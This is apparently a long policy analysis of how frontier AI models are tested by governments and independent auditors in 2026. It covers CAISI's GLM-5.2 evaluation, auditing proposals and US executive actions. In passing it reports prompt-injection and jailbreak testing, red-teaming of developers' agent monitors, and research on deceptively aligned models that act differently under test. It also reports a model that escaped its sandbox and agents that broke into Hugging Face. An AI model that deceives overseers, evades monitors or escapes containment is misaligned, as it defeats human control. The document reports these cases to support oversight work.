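CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is unusually useful because readers can compare it with the developer's own claims. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model on 16 June 2026. It called GLM-5.2 the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and placed its ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Claude Opus 4.8. Three weeks later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supported the first claim but not the second.

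CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran it on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's permission. It used the settings Z.ai recommended and checked its setup by repeating two of the company's own benchmark tests, which gave matching results. It then ran nine benchmarks, seven of which appear here with scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
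|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real software faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Answer olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
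| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The models are nearly level on mathematics and on GPQA Diamond, where all of them score above 90 per cent. Their scores are far apart on PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI wrote. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on it than even Opus 4.6, which is older than the two models Z.ai had chosen for comparison. Some of the contrast may arise because scores on the easier benchmarks are already near the maximum. CAISI got similar results when it repeated Z.ai's individual tests. The problem was the general claim Z.ai drew from the benchmarks it had chosen, and an outsider needed a different test to discover it.

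CAISI also combined its results into a single scale using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. A model that leads another by 400 points on this scale has ten times the odds of solving a task. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

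Z.ai had published no results on hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. CAISI tested all three. For hijacking, it gave GLM-5.2 a simulated office and planted attacks in the emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. When an automated system kept generating new attacks, the model resisted them for longer than other open models but not for as long as the American ones.

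The results on safeguards were less reassuring. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used well-known tricks to get round the refusals. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it was asked for a working attack with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

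The biology test measured only whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. A private laboratory could have measured the same things, so the published part of this evaluation made no visible use of the knowledge that is supposed to distinguish governments from other testers. The American models also kept the refusals they had learned in training, so the capability scores may be somewhat too low. The weights had already been public for three weeks, so anyone who had downloaded them could remove the safeguards regardless of what CAISI found.

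### Amodei's aviation model

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress treat frontier models much as it treats aircraft, which must pass the Federal Aviation Administration's checks before they can fly. A qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of computing power for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could "block or deter" the release.

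Amodei would accept testing by either a public agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. He insists that the state should have the power to act on the results, and that the law should limit this power to the four risks and guard against favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

Amodei used to favor lighter regulation. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, arguing that nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. He says Mythos Preview changed his mind by showing that the danger to cybersecurity was real. His earlier worry is still a reason to avoid rigid testing rules. He says that in Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework, a fixed list of requirements is very likely to direct most of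 the effort to things that turn out to matter little and leave out larger risks. A law is much harder to correct than a company policy, so the best version of his scheme would specify the four risks in statute and let the agency change the tests.

The comparison with aviation fits models that run only on their developers' servers better than it fits open-weight models. An agency can ground an aircraft after an accident, and a developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. For GLM-5.2 and its successors, a check before release is the only kind that could work, but an American agency has no authority over a release in Beijing.

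Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred a US-led international forum, which would in principle handle that difficulty better. But a forum can't block anything unless its members agree to enforce its decisions at home, so each member would still need something like Amodei's agency. Amodei also wants democracies to adopt compatible standards. A national agency seems the more useful first step because one country can create it without waiting for the others.

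### Money, access, scope and politics

CAISI would need to grow a great deal to do what Amodei has in mind. Thomas puts a good AI engineer's pay at $1 million a year, so the centre's entire allocation would hire ten of them and leave nothing for computing. ABC News reports that the centre hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, that his replacement resigned a few months later, and that it has had no permanent head since. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The British institute is the best evidence that governments can do this work, and the UK chose to fund it despite having a much smaller AI industry than the United States.

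Access is a harder problem, because money doesn't solve it. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 freely because anyone could download it, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased American model. Kelly relayed a report that the British institute did not receive the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A public tester that relies on developers for access has a reason to be tactful, much as a tester they pay does. Britain is adding another tie to these companies through its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI and will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Supporters of government testing correctly reply that a law requiring access would remove the need for tact. In the meantime, the US government has some influence as a customer, and CAISI has agreed to help evaluate models that federal agencies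 may buy.

A focus on national security also leaves out most of the ways a model might hurt ordinary users, such as by giving bad medical advice or harming children. It can even leave out dangers that frontier developers worry about, such as loss of control, which is on Amodei's list but not among the examples in CAISI's remit. AISI has a wider scope and has published experiments on how AI models persuade people. A narrow scope makes sense for a power to block releases, since officials can abuse a broad power more easily and consumer-protection agencies can deal with many other harms. It makes less sense for testing, because measuring a risk and publishing the result doesn't require a power to ban anything.

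The most serious objection to government testing is that politics could influence it. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would begin reporting to two White House officials. An unnamed White House source attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could easily happen at once. A president can also use testing against a company. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* discusses this fear, which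 became more concrete in June when the government ordered the withdrawal of Anthropic's models.

Publication would be one defence, but the record is mixed. ABC News went too far when it reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, since NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, as well as new guidance on incidents and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. But the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public can't hold the government to the framework without seeing it.

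Amodei's safeguards against favouritism would help, especially if a developer could challenge a blocked release in court. They would do less to stop officials from quietly letting a favoured company's model through, because that company would have no reason to sue. A law could address this by requiring the tester to publish its findings on every model, with the dangerous details removed, and by giving the tester's director a fixed term. The British institute would need similar protection, since it is also part of a government department.

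## The case for independent testers

Supporters of independent testers argue that neither developers nor governments should be the only judge of a model's safety, because both have an interest in the result. A developer earns money when its model passes a test, and a government may want its own industry to win or a particular company to lose. Supporters don't claim that independent testers are cleverer or more honest than the staff of OpenAI or CAISI.

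Many industries already rely on outsiders who see private information and publish conclusions about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies routinely open sensitive records to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, who are hackers paid to attack a company's systems. AI developers could not publish everything instead, because a full description of a safeguard would help people get round it and few readers could interpret the test data. The paper also cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a company certify too much of its own work.

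Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments could do the job alone. Most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary specialists. A system with several private auditors also spreads out the power over AI, because an official who wanted a lenient verdict would have to pressure each of them. They still want the state to set minimum requirements, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones.

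### Who the testers are

The best-known tester is METR, a non-profit that began inside the Alignment Research Center and became independent in December 2023. It is funded by donations, though developers also give it access to their models. METR's *Updates* lists pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, and several reviews of the risk reports that Anthropic writes about itself. METR also attacks the systems developers use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring, and a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

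In its first-year review, Apollo Research (2024) described its focus as "deceptively aligned" AI, meaning systems that appear to share their developers' goals while pursuing others. It built a demonstration for the UK AI Safety Summit in which language models strategically deceived their users under pressure. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo has since worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent such behaviour, and that their joint work showed that a model's awareness of being tested affects how it behaves.

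Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies subjects including rogue agents, child safety and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab also builds open tools so that others can do similar research. Commercial firms also test models for developers. These firms include Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra, and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside a model while it works.

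Some of these organisations also work with governments. METR is a partner of the British institute and gives technical help to the European Commission's AI Office. Such organisations are independent in that they don't take orders from governments or AI companies, but they do work with both.

### Confirming, challenging and adding capacity

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

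In confirmation, the outsider checks work the developer has already done. The simplest way is to run the same test again, as CAISI did with two of Z.ai's benchmarks. The outsider can also check whether a test measures the right thing. A model that answers questions about dangerous germs might be able to help make a weapon, or it might just know a lot of microbiology. The outsider can also do what the Forum calls a holistic review, which means following the developer's reasoning from the test results to the claim that the model is safe and looking for mistakes, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are mainly holistic reviews. The Forum admits that a reviewer who only reads documents learns how the safeguards are supposed to work, which may not be how they actually work.

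Robustness means testing the same safety claim with different methods, chosen by the outsider. METR's attacks on the monitoring systems are an example. Faithfully repeating the developer's tests would repeat any mistake built into them, so an outsider who uses different methods has a better chance of finding something the developer missed.

Supplementation means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as specialists in biological weapons or extra people in a busy month. It can make a test much better without making it much more independent, because the developer may still decide what to test. In a system card, "third-party testing" may refer to any of the three, and readers should find out which before relying on it.

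The Forum's members like outside testing on these terms, and OpenAI says that it protects the company against "self-confirmation". But in the Forum's account, the developer decides when to bring in testers and how deeply they look. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then a misaligned model could already have done harm inside the company, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Much of the risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as whether the company monitors every copy it runs. And a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Apollo Research argues that no examination of a final version could have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much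 earlier in development.

### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed plan for improving independent testing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks would require "deep, secure access to non-public information". They say that frontier AI auditing, defined this way, does not yet exist. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would benefit from greater demand for audits, but the paper openly describes the limits of outside testing. At the end of 2025, most outside testers had the same access as an ordinary customer, and their assessments soon went out of date.

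Under this plan, an auditor could interview staff and examine the model's internals, how the developer trained it, how the company divides its computing power between projects, and the records of its safety decisions. If a document is too sensitive to hand over, part of the audit team might read it on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system might summarise it for the team.

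The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm. That is much wider than CAISI's focus on national security. Brundage and colleagues compared their list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The list covered every incident except those that did little damage or did not involve frontier AI, such as incidents with self-driving cars.

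Audits differ in how much they take on trust, so the plan grades them on four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and count METR's review of an early Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly reaches conclusions about a particular system. An outsider who reads such an audit can conclude that the developer's reasoning holds up if the facts it supplied were true and complete.

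At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the risks of the company as a whole. From a good result, an outsider could learn something about how the developer handles its unreleased models as well as the one it sells.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At these levels, the auditor would assume even less and check more claims directly. At AAL-4, an outsider could conclude that the company had not deceived the auditor about anything important. No audit so far can support that conclusion, so a company that passes one may still have deceived its auditor. Financial auditors have long had trouble with people who believe that a clean audit rules out fraud.

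Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, which would lapse if those assumptions stopped being true, for example because the developer had changed the model. They would examine things that change slowly, such as company culture, periodically, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor the rest continuously.

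The plan proposes eight steps. Companies, donors, investors and insurers would fund research into audit quality, and policymakers would create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The testers would set up an accreditation programme. New legal protections would cover researchers who test models in good faith. Governments would decide what insurers may exclude from their policies, and require audits when they buy AI. The last two steps are to research the methods that AAL-3 and AAL-4 need and run early trials of them.

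None of these steps would force a developer to accept an audit unless it wanted to sell to a government. The plan relies on customers, insurers and investors to reward companies that volunteer. Brundage and colleagues recognize that if only responsible companies pay for audits, they bear a cost that careless rivals avoid. That is a good argument for a legal requirement, which their eight steps do not include.

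### Testers inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic similar to that of its employees, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

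*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR's six people have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. It compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside the largest banks.

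A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms that three of the teams work under show how broadly the word "embedded" can be applied.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with a promise of ongoing access | Six people for four months | A team that OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
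| Scope | Models, safety practices and how the company manages risk | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Publication | Its own risk assessments, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the company may remove | Material in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
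| What the tester may say about removals | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the other two assignments. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures the company's own tests missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and in the Forum's terms it is closer to supplementation than to a check on the company.

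Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but does not think it keeps Altman's promise. Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

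These limits matter because outsiders learn where to look by talking to employees. An assessor would want to meet the staff who worried about OpenAI's security before the Hugging Face break-in, but they might be reluctant to talk if the company has to know first. The ban on publishing results about internal models is also a serious restriction, since the model that escaped its sandbox to reach GitHub was unreleased. If Transluce found something similar, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public.

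Anthropic's written terms are better, but the public may still see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out three weeks after the announcement, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a much broader right than the one it had described in October, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

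This is more or less how auditing should work, with an expert examining the secret evidence and the public seeing the conclusion. But people trust financial auditors partly because a regulator can punish careless ones. No regulator yet oversees METR in this way, so its readers have to rely on its reputation.

### Regulatory markets and licensed verifiers

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licenses private regulators, and each developer must buy the services of one of them. The private regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of reaching the goals. A government might decide, for example, that no model may help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and leave the licensed regulators to work out how to check that. Officials would not need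 to redesign the tests every few months, but they would need some of the same scarce expertise to recognise a bad regulator.

Fathom has spent two years developing a version of this idea and calls the private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Its paper *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes that the government set safety outcomes and that licensed IVOs compete to verify that AI systems meet them. Companies would opt in to gain a trusted mark and more legal certainty. An IVO would have to examine the model with its own tools and methods, not just check that the company had followed its own procedures.

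The biggest difference from Hadfield and Clark's plan is that Fathom would let companies choose whether to take part in the system for ordinary harm to people and property. Access to insurance would be one of the rewards for joining. Fathom thinks the stakes are too high to make participation optional for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

Politicians have begun to take up the idea. Virginia ordered a study of it in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill under which CAISI would license IVOs to watch frontier models for catastrophic risk. An IVO that found an imminent threat would notify the US Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene.

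Fathom criticises a rival plan from OpenAI, under which each developer would hire its own auditor and CAISI would set only the audit method. A method covers how to measure a risk but not how much risk is acceptable, so Fathom wants the government to decide that too. A public body should make that choice, but until someone works out which test results show that a model has crossed a threshold, the government's goal may be so general that the IVO ends up deciding what it means.

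### Objections and replies

All these plans need qualified testers, and the Frontier Model Forum says there are few. METR, which is working inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, attacked their monitoring with teams of only one or two people. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, partly because METR has too few staff.

Supporters can reply that those tiny teams found weaknesses the companies had missed, and that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Brundage and colleagues suggest that smaller organisations could form consortia to cover more subjects. But rapid growth also brings security risks, because every new tester with deep access is another place from which secrets could leak. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing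 sensitive.

Testers and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic. A developer could also buy a tester. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned it down.

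Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and staff to wait before moving between auditors and developers. OpenAI's programme has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Long waiting periods would shrink a pool of experts that is already too small. The standard Gyges takes from accounting is the right one to aim for, but for now strict disclosure and several testers with different backgrounds seem more realistic.

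Competition between testers could make matters worse, because developers may choose the most lenient one. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Testers of frontier AI could be similarly dependent, because only a handful of companies develop it.

Supporters would take away the licences of lenient verifiers and use standard contracts to stop companies from seeking out an easier one. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones. A regulator could also assign a verifier to each developer, which would remove most of a verifier's incentive to be lenient. This would also remove much of the competition, but that seems acceptable for the most serious risks.

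Finally, a developer can withdraw the access it has given. Gyges notes that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The worry is plausible, since Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic turned the British institute away in the same month that it promised to let evaluators in.

Testers' main protection is the right to complain publicly. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm what an employee told it. This makes it harder for a developer to withdraw access quietly, but it deters refusal only if refusing would look worse than what the tester might find. A legal right of access would not depend on a developer's fear of embarrassment, and it would also cover developers that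 have not invited testers in.

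## How testing works in the United States

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training the largest AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report their training plans and red-teaming results to the Commerce Department. President Trump repealed that order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No federal rule has since required developers to report their tests.

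The states now impose the binding duties. The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, including CAISI's agreements with developers and a June 2026 executive order. But ten days after Trump signed that order, the Commerce Department used export law to force two of the most capable models off the market.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump nearly signed a much stricter order. According to The Next Web, a draft required a 90-day review before release and gave the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. He scrapped the signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The version he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), makes the review voluntary and caps it at 30 days. Much of the order is about protecting computer systems from attack, and only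 section 3 deals with testing.

Section 3 first requires the Treasury, the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) and Homeland Security to create a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency, decides which models cross it after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, whose first testing agreements with developers were almost two years old by then.

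Supporters of government testing should welcome the NSA's role, since its staff can use intelligence that CAISI cannot use in its unclassified evaluations. But the process covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model.

The order lets the agencies set the threshold, and they share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the government could publish what triggers a review and still keep its tests secret. Export rules for encryption, for example, stated the key lengths that brought a product under control. The 2023 order used computing power as its trigger. A company knows how much computing power it will use before it starts training, but it can evade the trigger with more efficient methods.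 A test of hacking ability tracks the danger more closely, but a developer can't tell before paying for the training whether its model will face a review.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and security. Developers can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

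The order limits the government's access to a model to 30 days and places it before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The government therefore sees the model first, then the trusted partners, then the public. The order doesn't limit the time between release to trusted partners and release to the public, so a model could go through the whole process as written and still reach the public months later. Many summaries wrongly describe the 30 days as running up to public release, including *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) and The Next Web's account.

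Section 3 of the order states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This concession is smaller than it looks because, as Just Security points out, the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute to rely on, and the order cites none.

The Congressional Research Service says that major developers may decline to take part in the voluntary review, that officials may define covered models too narrowly, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will get.

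### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos. Anthropic now needed a licence before letting any foreign person use either model, even a foreign employee in its American offices. The company said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

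The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the letter to a warning from another American company. Researchers had reportedly found a way past the safeguards that gave access to the models' full hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* tentatively identifies the company as Amazon and objects that the decision did not follow any formal testing or agreed threshold. Anthropic maintained that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

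Almost any safeguard fails against some attack, so finding one successful attack is not very informative by itself. A proper test of Anthropic's defence would have measured how reliably the attack works, how much harmful help it yields, and whether rival models do any better. CAISI makes such comparisons, as it did for GLM-5.2. If the government made one before sending the letter, it has not published it.

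The legal basis was new as well. The Commerce Department regularly sends companies private "is-informed" letters telling them that they need a licence for a particular export, and has often used them to stop chip shipments to specific customers in China. In its letter to Anthropic, the department cited its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and its power to require licences for exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds three new features in how the department used these powers.

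- The letter appears to treat an AI model itself as controlled technology. A Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only model weights.
- It treats using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department's export bureau took the view that remote access to software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power already.
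- It applies to every foreign person in the world, although the rule on military intelligence names particular countries.

Mayer Brown also thinks the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. The weak point is the ban's breadth, since the concern was about a few hostile agencies but the ban also covered people such as a Canadian accountant. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's statutory authority.

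The government began easing the controls on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, but not Fable 5. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after Anthropic added more safeguards. The company said it would restore access the next day. The models had been off the market for 19 days. Because the controls no longer exist, a court may never decide whether they were legal.

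### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. It first showed the government what the model could do and then, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman told his followers that this was "bad news" (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). De Mooy writes that roughly 100 organisations had access and that the government published no criteria for choosing them.

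News broke on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, which took place the next day. The release followed the sequence in section 3, from government to trusted partners to the public. But although section 3 gives officials no say over when a model moves from trusted partners to the public, OpenAI waited for their approval.

The White House said it finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, but did not publish it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying that a document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. The administration went through the framework with selected companies on 4 August. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked among other things which models it covers.

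Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Several people briefed on the August meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

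Two of these choices weaken the testing. The first excludes open models, which most need a check before release because nobody can recall published weights. A possible reason is that Chinese developers publish many of the best open models and would ignore an American review anyway, but that does not explain excluding American open models.

The preference for testing nearly finished models makes sense for judging what the public will get, since an early version may differ a good deal from the final one. But Apollo Research objects to late testing because a model can do harm inside the company before it is finished.

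Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry in the industry that firms outside the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know nothing about. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but wants the government to publish at least how many models it reviews, how long the reviews take and how they end. She also relays a report that the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI has since published several on Chinese models, so any such instruction either applied only to American models or did not last.

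### The dispute over licensing

Critics say all this amounts to a licensing system. Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the Lawfare one, concedes that no single step creates such a system but argues that together they do. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI complied two weeks after Anthropic lost its two best models, and Conner thinks the threat to other developers was clear.

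The libertarian Adam Thierer shares the left-leaning Center for American Progress's complaint. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he said that the administration's first priority appeared to be "taking down Anthropic". The suspicion is understandable, because the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk in February and has been fighting it in court since. Transformer calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because it is arbitrary and takes effect only after customers have come to depend on a model.

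The administration describes the same events differently, as the use of an emergency power against one company and a voluntary request to another. Officials call the framework voluntary, and the order explicitly disclaims licensing. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter justified the controls because military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. The department withdrew the controls once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, as one would expect if safety was the concern.

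The critics' account of June and July is closer to the truth, because a company that has just seen a competitor's products disappear is not in a good position to refuse a request from the same government. But the word "system" overstates how organized the process was. A licensing system normally tells applicants what they have to show, how long a decision will take and where they can appeal, and developers had none of this information in the summer of 2026. There is also little evidence that the practice has become permanent, since it consists mainly of two cases two weeks apart. OpenAI may have complied out of fear or out of a sincere wish to help officials design a better process. Because it complied, nobody learned what would have happened if it had refused.

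By autumn the administration was again relying on companies' promises. Duball reports that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" at the signing of the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September. The commitment had no dates until December, when the six companies agreed to some with the White House's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor its models' safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

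The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the standards exist, and the companies will set those standards themselves. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The pledges could still matter for Meta and Nvidia, which have announced nothing like Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

### California's SB 53

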